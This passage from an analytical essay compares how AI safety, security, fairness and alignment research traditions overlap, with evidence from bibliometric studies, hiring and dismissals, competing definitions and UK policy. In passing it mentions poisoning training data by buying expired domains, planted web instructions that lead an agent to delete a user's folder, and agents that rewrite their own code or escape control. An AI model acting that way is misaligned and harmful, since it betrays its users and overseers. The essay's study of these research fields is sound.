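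The choice of papers also limits the comparison. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh selected ethics papers by where they appeared and most safety papers by who wrote them. A fairness paper at a general machine-learning conference is therefore left out of the ethics group, and a different list of organisations might have given different results for safety. Only one annotator chose the topics, so nobody can tell how often a second reader would have chosen others.

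### How much safety research concerns robustness

The earlier review was Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected with 11 influential works and narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images. Adversarial attacks came sixth. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, which included agents that rewrite their own code, as well as arguments about malevolent superintelligence. They concluded that AI safety continues the older engineering work of making technology reliable. They want people who doubt the predictions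 of human extinction to feel able to work on safety too.

The review's search was bound to find robustness research, because "robust" was one of the search terms. Excluding papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI reduced this problem. But the review leaves out the alignment tradition's web forums, such as LessWrong, and it ends less than a year after ChatGPT's release. It is good evidence that "AI safety" can describe a lot of ordinary engineering, but weaker evidence of how people who call themselves AI safety researchers spend their time.

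In their 2026 comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that "robustness and adversarial resilience" was the most common type of remedy in safety papers. That category combines protection against accidents with protection against attackers, so its size can't show how much of the work belongs to the security tradition.

### Where security research goes missing

Neither study treats security as a separate group, which is their most important limit for comparing security with fairness. Roytburg and Miller's safety terms include "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "red teaming", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count adversarial attacks as a safety risk. If a security researcher and an alignment researcher write a paper on jailbreaks together, both studies treat it as ordinary safety research, so a collaboration between two traditions looks like one within a single field.

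Roytburg and Miller's network also contains few papers from security venues. SaTML supplied only 130 papers, and the 112 that passed the filters make up under 2% of the final 6,442. FAccT supplied 814. The four main security conferences are absent: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). NDSS alone accepted 211 papers in 2025 (Okhravi and Pöpper, *NDSS’25 Statistics*, 2025) and 265 in 2026 (NDSS Symposium, 2026). A researcher who publishes attacks at both NeurIPS and USENIX Security would enter the network only through the NeurIPS papers.

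*Whose fairness?* (2026) maps 2,502 authors of research on AI bias to find out whether a few countries and institutions dominate the field, but it doesn't cover security research.

### Language-model papers at security conferences

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a count for the security conferences. It identified 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that could not have existed without a language model, drawn from the four main security conferences and four software engineering conferences. About half examined the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models as tools, for example to find bugs in code.

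Evertz and colleagues put 14 of the papers under the heading "Generative AI Safety" and 24 under security in language models, so these security researchers use "safety" as one of their own categories. They also cite a 2024 IEEE S&P paper on using a language model to moderate online hate, a subject that would have suited FAccT.

The numbers have probably grown a lot since then. NDSS received 1,311 submissions for 2025, up from 694 the year before, and the most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers was the security of machine learning, AI and language models. In NDSS Symposium's *NDSS'25 Insights* (2025), Christina Pöpper, who co-chaired the programme committee, describes a rapid turn towards AI. She also notes that a Chinese ranking had just promoted the conference, which seems to have brought in many more submissions from China, so interest in AI explains only part of the increase.

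A conference's session titles are a poor guide to what its papers study. In 2025, CCS held a session called "LLMs and Web Security", listed in dblp's *Proceedings of the 2025 ACM SIGSAC Conference on Computer and Communications Security* (2025). The first three papers in the session were about solving CAPTCHAs with a language model, the rules that websites set for AI companies' bots, and how well models can decipher obfuscated JavaScript, and none of them was about a chatbot's guardrails.

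*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) reports a count of language-model papers at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 4,077 CHI papers from 2020 to 2024 for terms such as "language model" and "ChatGPT", and found 152 relevant papers, or 3.7%. Nobody seems to have published a matching count for FAccT, although it would not be difficult. Until someone counts these papers at FAccT and the security conferences, any claim about which tradition publishes more on language models is a guess.

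*LLLMs* (2025) surveys research on the limitations of language models. Bias and fairness fell from about 17% of this research in the second quarter of 2023 to 10% at the end of 2024. Among preprints, security risks rose from around 9% to 11%. The figures suggest that fairness became relatively less prominent, but the number of fairness papers may still have risen if the total grew fast enough.

### Attack papers and defence papers

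A security habit may also show in the kind of paper a conference accepts. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 overview papers on AI security and privacy and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defences. There were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for each defence. The ratio varied greatly with the conference:

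| Conference | Main subject | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |

Zhang thinks attacks are easier to publish because reviewers hold defences to a stricter standard. But the high ratio at CVPR shows that the preference for attacks extends beyond security conferences.

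The figures have other possible explanations. Researchers may send their attacks to security conferences and their defences to machine-learning conferences, regardless of what reviewers prefer. The overview papers also affect the result, since a paper organised around a type of attack will cite more attacks. The paper with the highest ratio, on black-box attacks, cited more than 34 attacks for each defence. Companies also often keep their defences secret, so publication records understate how much defensive work people do.

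### A study that would compare security with fairness

A better study would have to separate the traditions before measuring the distance between them. It could work as follows:

1. Collect all papers from 2020 to 2026 at the four main security conferences, SaTML, FAccT, AIES and the largest machine-learning conferences, along with developers' system cards.
2. Have two people independently pick out the papers that examine how a language model behaves, leaving out those that only use one as a tool.
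3. Assign authors to a tradition by where they published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and put people with no earlier papers in a group of their own.
4. Record whether each paper describes an attacker, reports an attack success rate, compares groups of people or says who would suffer the harm.
5. Count the collaborations between traditions, and compare the result with networks that shuffle publication histories among authors who have written similar numbers of papers.

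The third step would avoid the circularity in Roytburg and Miller's homophily figure, because an author's label would no longer depend on the papers under study. It would also separate security from alignment, at least for people with a record in security. Alignment researchers would be harder to label because they have no main conference, so the study would need to include their earlier preprints and forum posts.

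The fourth step could help show who influenced whom. If fairness researchers started describing attackers in their papers only after working with security researchers or citing them, that would be fairly good evidence that the habit came from security. If they started before any contact, the widely reported jailbreaks of 2023 would be a likelier cause. The same test would work for security researchers who start to compare failure rates between groups of people.

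System cards need separate treatment because they seldom explain who chose a test or why. If a developer reports an attack success rate but no comparison between languages, what its staff learned in earlier jobs may explain the choice. Employment records are better evidence of that background than lists of papers.

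## What hiring and dismissals show

Job moves show which skills employers will pay for, but not who persuaded whom. A laboratory might hire an expert on attacks because she changed its managers' minds, because they already agreed with her, or because customers want an expert to test the product. Dismissals are just as hard to interpret, because managers may dislike a team's advice or may be cutting every team that brings in no money.

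AI companies don't usually publish how many of their safety staff come from security, fairness or alignment research, and nobody outside the companies seems to have compiled such figures. The best available evidence is a set of individual cases with known dates. Famous researchers and teams that were shut down are overrepresented in it, because routine hiring rarely makes the news.

### Nicholas Carlini's move to Anthropic

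Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 under David Wagner, his co-author on several of those attacks. On his website, Carlini lists three best-paper awards from security conferences and three from ICML, a machine-learning conference. He also describes an attack on the large image collections that developers use for training. These collections consist of links, some of which pointed to expired web domains. He gained control over 0.01% of each collection by buying a few of these domains, without using gradients.

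Carlini joined Google Brain, which Google later merged into DeepMind, after his doctorate. In *Career Update* (March 2025), Carlini explained why he was leaving. He believes research on security and flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", and scientific papers should not read like press releases or legal briefs. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, that getting papers approved had become much harder, and that he had kept publishing only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say".

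This is one side of a dispute, and Carlini kept the details private. But others have described similar restrictions. According to Transformer, in about 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to limit what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything that might make the company look bad.

Carlini had also considered a university post and a new security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence the design of the most advanced models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he could easily leave if the job went badly. Before accepting, he spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic's staff, from co-founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they shared his views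 on publishing security research. Anthropic later withheld the details of some of its cryptographic findings, an exception to publishing by default.

He acknowledged that Anthropic had given him assurances that others might not get. His case is therefore good evidence that employers competed for a leading expert on attacks, but it is little guide to the prospects of an ordinary security graduate.

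Carlini committed to only a year at Anthropic. He was still there in June 2026, when Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) named him as one of three senior technical employees due to meet the US Commerce Department. The government had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, which were offline. The programmer Simon Willison writes on his blog that the government acted because of a jailbreak, which Anthropic called potentially narrow. When Carlini began breaking image defences, a successful attack mostly embarrassed other researchers. Now a company could lose its product over a jailbreak, which gives it a commercial reason to employ people who understand attacks.

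His work has also moved beyond attacks on models. In February 2026 he described how a team of Claude agents had built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. By April he was discussing how AI models find security flaws in ordinary software.

Carlini also has links to the alignment tradition. The page *Nicholas Carlini* from MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, lists control, scheming and deception among his subjects. In a 2024 talk, which Willison quotes, he told alignment researchers that people in his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years with very limited progress on one small problem. He added, "You all have a harder problem and maybe less time." The talk is more direct evidence of an attempt to persuade than a job title is, though it doesn't show whether anyone in the audience changed their plans.

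### Other security careers

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how to make machine learning withstand attacks. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and soon became chair of its safety and security committee, which can delay a model's release. That power makes him harder for the company to ignore than an attack specialist hired without it, but his appointment doesn't show how often the committee has delayed a release.

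Kolter also founded Gray Swan, the company that estimated Astra's resistance to prompt injection, with his colleague Matt Fredrikson and a doctoral student, Andy Zou. The three had written a 2023 paper with Carlini and others about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Another academic, Yaron Singer of Harvard, co-founded the testing company Robust Intelligence, which the network-equipment maker Cisco bought in 2024.

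Fairness researchers have also founded testing companies. Rumman Chowdhury founded Parity, which audited algorithms, before Twitter hired her in 2021. Customers have therefore paid for both security and fairness testing, but we can't tell from a few companies how large either market is.

### Gebru, Mitchell and Google

Timnit Gebru, one of the two Gender Shades auditors, co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for complying and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. In December, Google immediately ended her employment and called it a resignation. Gebru says the company fired her. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had ignored too much relevant research.

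Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell had also helped write the disputed paper, under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

Gebru went on to found a research institute independent of technology companies, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face. When other companies cut their ethics teams, Gebru told a newspaper, in a story reposted by Prasashan, that those companies "just want to win the race" and saw anyone doing anything else as useless.

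Carlini and Gebru both came into conflict with Google over the approval of research papers. This suggests that Google did not simply welcome criticism from security researchers and suppress it from fairness researchers. But Carlini chose when to leave and had three attractive options, whereas Gebru lost her job within days. Their traditions may help explain the difference, as may the four years between the two cases, the people involved, and the content of Gebru's paper, which questioned whether companies should keep building ever larger language models.

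### The team closures of 2022 and 2023

Twitter closed its ethical AI team, which Chowdhury led, in November 2022. According to Fortune (2023), the closure came days before the first of the mass layoffs under the company's new owner, Elon Musk. Musk went on to cut about three-quarters of the workforce, so almost any team was likely to lose most of its members. Twitter had also dismissed its head of security, Peiter Zatko, in January 2022, under the previous management. Zatko was one of the L0pht hackers who had testified to the Senate in 1998.

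Microsoft is a clearer case because it kept about 95% of its workforce when it cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023. Those cuts included everyone on the ethics and society team, according to MediaWell's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* reports that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The reorganisation therefore accounts for roughly 23 of the 30 lost places, although the layoffs attracted most of the attention.

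The team helped product designers apply Microsoft's responsible AI principles. A former employee said that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." Before it closed, the team had been looking for risks in Microsoft's plans to use OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said its total spending on such work was rising. The company also told Fortune (2023) that its product teams now had people accountable for putting the principles into practice. This can work well, since someone inside a product team hears about a design early enough to change it. But that person may report to the manager whose deadline an objection would threaten, which makes it harder to object.

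Microsoft cut its ethics team but kept its AI red team. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison within one company, and it fits the claim that employers valued security methods more. The comparison is imperfect because the red team also tested for offensive output and drew on responsible AI specialists, so some of the ethics team's concerns may have reached products through its work.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later in 2023. TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development* reports that the company moved members to other teams, including one working on AI infrastructure, and that a spokesman promised continued investment in safe and responsible AI. Some members kept their jobs but moved to more technical work, so counting layoffs would miss the change.

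The only overall figure comes from the Financial Times. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* summarises the newspaper's finding that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter had cut dozens of responsible AI staff, among tens of thousands of layoffs. Google said the claims about it were inaccurate and that it was still investing in these teams.

"Dozens" is hard to interpret without knowing how many such people the companies employed. Cutting 50 of 100 would be a reduction of half, but cutting 50 of 1,000 would be a reduction of 5%, the same share as Microsoft's overall reduction.

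### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July 2026 after less than a year. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did not plan to replace her directly. OpenAI said that several research teams dealt with ethics while building models and that the work did not belong to one person or team.

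Bakalar came from political science rather than computing. She wrote her doctorate on speech in democratic life and later worked at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community. Facebook hired her in 2019, while it was still dealing with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on about 87 million users.

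In *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's big companies don't need ethicists again"), an essay from Tencent's research institute, 波波夫 (2026) describes how she turned abstract principles at Facebook into checks that engineers could carry out at each stage of a product's life. The essay also says that companies find people who can do this work by following the papers, seminars and projects of well-known university centres. Her project at Princeton had already turned philosophical questions into practical case studies.

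The essay attributes both of her later moves to commercial pressure. That can only partly explain why she left Meta, Facebook's parent company, because she stayed for well over a year after it broke up the Responsible AI team in 2023. The essay is stronger in its general argument that a company ethicist may have prestige but no power to stop a release, and that if everyone is responsible for ethics, nobody has the specific job of objecting.

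Her case is also an imperfect measure of how OpenAI treats the fairness tradition. She worked there on how to develop models ethically, how people interact with them, and whether machines could be conscious, which are different questions from whether a system fails one group more often than another.

That same month, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) initially reported, based on a Financial Times story, that the company had shut down its Preparedness team. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned parts of the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. No one appears to have lost a job, though Constantin points out that no single team now has an overall view of the risks.

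OpenAI had therefore divided up work on catastrophic risk much as Microsoft and Meta had divided up work on ethics. But OpenAI said it still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The company's 2025 framework tracks exactly these subjects. It does not track bias, and OpenAI named no successor for its ethicist. A company probably needs somebody in charge of each risk its safety policy lists, so the list may protect jobs as well as guide research.

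Researchers in the alignment tradition have also lost teams and left companies. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, after both of its leaders left. Ramesh mentions that Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, also left in 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were not acting responsibly. A resignation on principle reflects the researcher's judgement of the company, so it is weaker evidence of the company's priorities than a layoff.

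### What Anthropic advertises for

In early 2026 Anthropic advertised for a research scientist to work on cybersecurity in its Frontier Red Team. The hire would work with the company's security, safeguards and policy staff to build tools that defend the world against cyberattacks that use AI. Anthropic expected models to reach expert or superhuman ability in several areas of cybersecurity that year.

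Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* web page lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Featured projects include a service that finds vulnerabilities in open-source software and research on using language models to prove that programs are correct. Many of the newer projects use a model to find and repair flaws in other people's software, whereas the work that made adversarial machine learning famous, such as Carlini's early attacks, made models fail.

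The growing demand for security skills therefore has at least two causes. Companies need people who can test guardrails and people who understand what a model capable of hacking might do. Anthropic would need the second group even if its managers had never accepted the security tradition's view of safety. One team's recruitment can't show what other laboratories or government institutes look for.

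### Recruits from the alignment tradition

Many safety researchers join AI labs from fields other than security and fairness. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied questions such as how soon powerful AI might arrive. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his new job as helping to design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. Fairness researchers might have wanted a say in that work, since it affects how a chatbot treats its users.

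Transformer describes the network behind such careers. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. It and like-minded donors fund training programmes such as MATS, where applications rose about twentyfold in three years. The evaluation organisation METR has hired people from the big laboratories and from organisations that fund or recruit for AI safety. The network also extends into government. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

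Personal contacts also affect hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on somebody he already knew than to check a stranger. This is understandable, but it puts fairness researchers at a disadvantage if they attend different conferences and know different people. It may also disadvantage security researchers who are less well known than Carlini.

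### Did security researchers replace fairness researchers?

In the best-known cases, the cuts to fairness teams came before the security hiring, contrary to the claim that the two happened together. Most of the documented ethics cuts came between late 2022 and the end of 2023, while Carlini's move, Kolter's appointment and the Anthropic advertisement came between 2024 and 2026. The employers also differed. Twitter and Meta ran social networks and had set up their ethics teams partly in response to public criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI develop advanced models, and a jailbreak or a cyberattack directly threatens their business.

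Some fairness researchers stayed in the field after their teams closed. Within months of losing her job at Twitter, Chowdhury was designing the DEF CON challenges, which built on the bias bounty her Twitter team had run there.

Some evidence suggests that when companies reorganised, people working on attacks or catastrophic risks more often kept a named leader and a defined task, while ethics tended to become everyone's responsibility. Microsoft and OpenAI both fit this pattern, but two companies are a small sample, and journalists covered them because something had gone wrong.

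Counting job titles also misses some of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic still test their models for bias, and an engineer who runs those tests may have learned how from papers presented at FAccT without ever holding a job with "ethics" in its title. A useful headcount would therefore record what people do and where they trained, and follow them after their teams close.

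## Competing definitions of AI safety and their official use

Researchers disagree about whether AI safety covers every harm from AI, only unintended harm, or mainly catastrophes. The definition can protect whole fields of research, because funders use definitions to decide which proposals to consider and governments use them to decide what their experts should test.

### Three definitions and four cases

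In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest definition, which counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems.

Lin and colleagues argue for a narrower definition, in which a system is safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operation. A driverless car may therefore be safe in normal traffic but insecure because hackers can take control of it. A medical system may keep patients' records secure and still be unsafe because it is biased.

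Under the catastrophe definition, AI safety mainly or entirely concerns catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this definition but find it throughout the alignment tradition. They also argue that people often state one definition and use another in practice. For example, Wikipedia's article on AI safety began with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field is particularly concerned with risks to human existence.

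The definitions give different results in four cases:

| Case | Any harm | Unintended harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks women down | Safety | Safety | Not safety |
| A jailbreak produces weapons advice | Safety | Security | Safety, if the advice could help someone kill many people |
| A thief copies a model | Safety, if the thief could do harm with it | Security | Safety, if the model could help cause a catastrophe |
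| An agent disobeys its user | Safety | Safety, unless an attacker caused it | Safety, if such disobedience could lead to a catastrophe |

Lin and colleagues' definitions of safety and security cover accidents and attacks well, but not an owner who does harm with a system that works as intended. Suppose the employer wanted the hiring tool to reject women. The harm is then deliberate, so it falls outside their definition of safety, but nobody has attacked the tool, so it doesn't fit their definition of security either.

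Lin and colleagues treat a chatbot's avoidance of inherently harmful instructions as a matter of safety, and its resistance to jailbreaks as a matter of security. By these definitions, a chatbot that tells a user how to poison someone when asked plainly has a safety failure, while one that refuses at first but gives the same answer when the question is reworded has a security failure. The distinction may help engineers choose a fix, but the potential harm to a victim is the same in both cases.

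Even the broadest definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, leaves out some work to prevent model theft. A company that loses a model to a competitor suffers harm, but the AI system did not cause it. Under this definition, protecting the model's weights is therefore safety research when the aim is to keep them from terrorists, but not when it is to preserve the company's income. A security researcher would treat either theft as a loss of confidentiality.

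An agent that disobeys its user poses a practical problem for any organisation with separate safety and security teams. If an agent deletes a folder that its user told it to leave alone, it may have misunderstood the user, or it may have followed an instruction that somebody planted on a web page. The user sees the same missing folder either way, so someone has to examine what the agent read before the organisation can decide which team should handle the incident.

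Lin and colleagues accept that safety and security affect each other, but they want separate terms, which they think would help funders and regulators direct money and rules to the right problem. They also know that many people use "safety" more broadly. For example, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers malicious use.

### The case for the broad definition

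Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not rely on how people already use the term. They ask which definition would be best to have, a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. Their argument has six steps:

1. The boundaries of a field influence whom researchers work with, what funders pay for and which experts politicians consult.
2. A good definition of AI safety should therefore do two things: explain what the field's typical projects have in common, and help to reduce harm from AI.
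3. What typical projects have in common is the aim of preventing harm. Little else connects a philosopher who asks whether intelligent machines would seek power with an engineer who builds a detector for unusual inputs.
4. A narrower definition would leave out some of these projects, and a broader one would add projects that have nothing in common with them.
5. A research community reduces harm most effectively if it chooses projects by how much harm they would prevent. If it excludes some kinds of harm or some methods in advance, it will miss good projects.
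6. The broad definition therefore does both jobs better than any alternative.

Most of their support for the fourth step comes from technical research. Engineers usually experiment on existing models, and their methods seldom depend on how large the possible harm is. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained similar text. Under the catastrophe definition, a researcher who studies today's models also has to argue that the results will apply to future ones. If two teams ran the same experiment, only the team that added this argument would be doing safety research.

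Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in engineered systems and tries to reduce them. This definition would exclude philosophical arguments about advanced AI and proposals to license the most powerful models.

The fifth step is the weakest because it compares a broad community that chooses its projects well with narrow communities that are not allowed to. A real community with a broad definition might choose projects by following fashion or its largest donor. A narrow field also does no damage if other people cover the rest, just as oncologists treat the cancers that heart surgeons don't. The argument therefore depends on the definition of "safety" determining who gets funding and access to ministers.

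Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. Shared conferences would help the two groups of researchers learn from each other. Merging teams is riskier, since the reorganisations at Microsoft and OpenAI suggest that ethics can be left without an advocate when everyone is made responsible for it.

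### Does a definition this broad guide anyone?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that their definition of AI safety is narrow enough to give guidance because it leaves out a good deal. Work can fall outside it if it doesn't aim to reduce harm. For example, someone may ask whether a company has the right to exercise so much power, even if it harms nobody, or want a court to explain its decision because the defendant deserves an explanation. Others seek justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, or look for ways that AI could improve political representation.

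This shows that the definition has limits, but a funder still has to choose among the projects within them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's rule is to choose those that would reduce harm most. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects, with invented numbers. One would save 1,000 people a year from wrongful rejection by hiring software. The other would reduce by a tenth the risk of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. The average number of lives saved each year by preventing attacks is:

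lives saved = yearly risk of an attack × 0.1 × 1,000,000

The project saves an average of 1,000 lives a year if the annual risk is 1%, and one if it is 0.001%. The definition requires the funder to compare the projects, but it provides neither the probability nor a way to weigh a lost job against a death. The fairness and alignment traditions disagree most on these two questions.

People worried about catastrophe may fear that a broad field would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophic harm would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not. Models have become much more capable since they wrote, which gives this work a stronger claim to priority under their rule.

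Some people who care mainly about social harm also object to broad definitions of AI safety. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, called for governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thought campaigners should be wary of this broad framing. He argues in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023) that once people call a problem a safety issue, governments answer with audits, standards and reporting rules. Campaigners can then ask whether a company tested its workplace surveillance software properly, but find it harder to ask whether the company should be watching its workers at all.

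Chen cites President Truman's promise to protect Black Americans' right to safety as a precedent. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues that the promise led to better-organised police forces rather than less violence. The comparison is a warning rather than evidence about AI policy, and some audits have achieved more than Chen's argument suggests. After the Gender Shades audit, for instance, some companies eventually stopped selling face recognition to the police.

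Wang sees an advantage in leaving the term "AI safety" vague. He calls it a boundary object, an idea that different groups can use to work together without agreeing on its exact meaning. A vague term works for a speech or a broad executive order, but it works less well when an official has to reject a grant application or decide which models to test.

### A safety programme that excluded adversaries

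In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic research in the United States, invited proposals for a $20 million programme on safe machine learning. Its partners were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, a foundation. The NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), stated that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope".

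The NSF asked for ways to handle rare events, unfamiliar conditions and systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, list the conditions under which the system would be safe and provide rigorous evidence. Research on an agent that disobeys because of faulty training would have fitted the programme well, but a project on jailbreaks would not have, even if the jailbreak produced instructions for a weapon. The programme listed criminal justice as a possible application but did not mention bias, so it is unclear whether work on the hiring tool would have qualified.

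The NSF also rejected proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. That was more than a year before Ren and colleagues complained of safetywashing.

Despite this exclusion of adversaries, the US government still considered attacks important. Qi and colleagues point out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a separate programme for defending AI systems against deception. Dividing the work this way can prevent duplication, but it can also cause misunderstandings. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume the rules will cover attacks. Officials used to separating safety from security, as negotiators do in nuclear treaties, might then write rules that cover only accidents.

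The programme made its first awards, worth $10.9 million, later in 2023. It is good evidence that at least one major funder distinguished safety from security two years before Lin and colleagues recommended doing so. It also complicates the claim that security researchers took over the word "safety", since it deliberately excluded their main subject.

### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which could be "deliberate or accidental" and physical, psychological, social or economic. This is close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. The government defined AI security separately, as protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage or steal from them, and included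 both in the institute's work.

The institute planned early tests in four areas. Three covered how much models could help malicious users, how well safeguards worked, and whether models had abilities that might let them escape human control. The fourth covered societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The government also suggested the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias.

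On 14 February 2025 the UK's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But in the same announcement the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change".

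A spokesperson for Kyle's department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025). As a statement of what the government intended, this contradicts the 2023 plan, which listed biased outputs under the heading "Evaluation priorities". The institute may have done little of that work in practice. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, who had led it from the beginning, said that it had always focused on security. If so, the new name described the staff's work better than the founding plan did, but the government still withdrew a public commitment.

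In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was not reassured. He told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the wider harms it had promised to address. The challenge may produce useful tools, but it cannot replace a team of government scientists who test the most advanced models.

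The government also used "security" in a new sense. In 2023 the word had meant protecting AI systems from attackers, which is roughly how Lin and colleagues define it, but in 2025 it meant protecting the country from people who use AI. Criminals who make abuse images with an unguarded image generator don't attack any AI system, yet they became one of the institute's main concerns. The institute's new name therefore uses "security" more as a home office or defence ministry would than as researchers in adversarial machine learning would.

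The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* describes the new remit as limited to harms with a clear perpetrator. That fits weapons, fraud and cyberattacks, but it overlooks part of Kyle's explanation. In his 24 February statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's report and added that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute's remit therefore still included AI agents that disobey instructions, even when no criminal is involved.

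By late 2026 that concern had become central to British policy. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Although the institute has "security" in its name, its warning concerns the subject of the alignment tradition.

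Ministers still use "safety" in its broad sense. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called "the safety of the British public" his non-negotiable priority. He began with social harms, including AI-generated intimate images of women and girls, before turning to increasingly powerful systems. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, a description that uses neither "safety" nor "security".

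### The American institute and the international network

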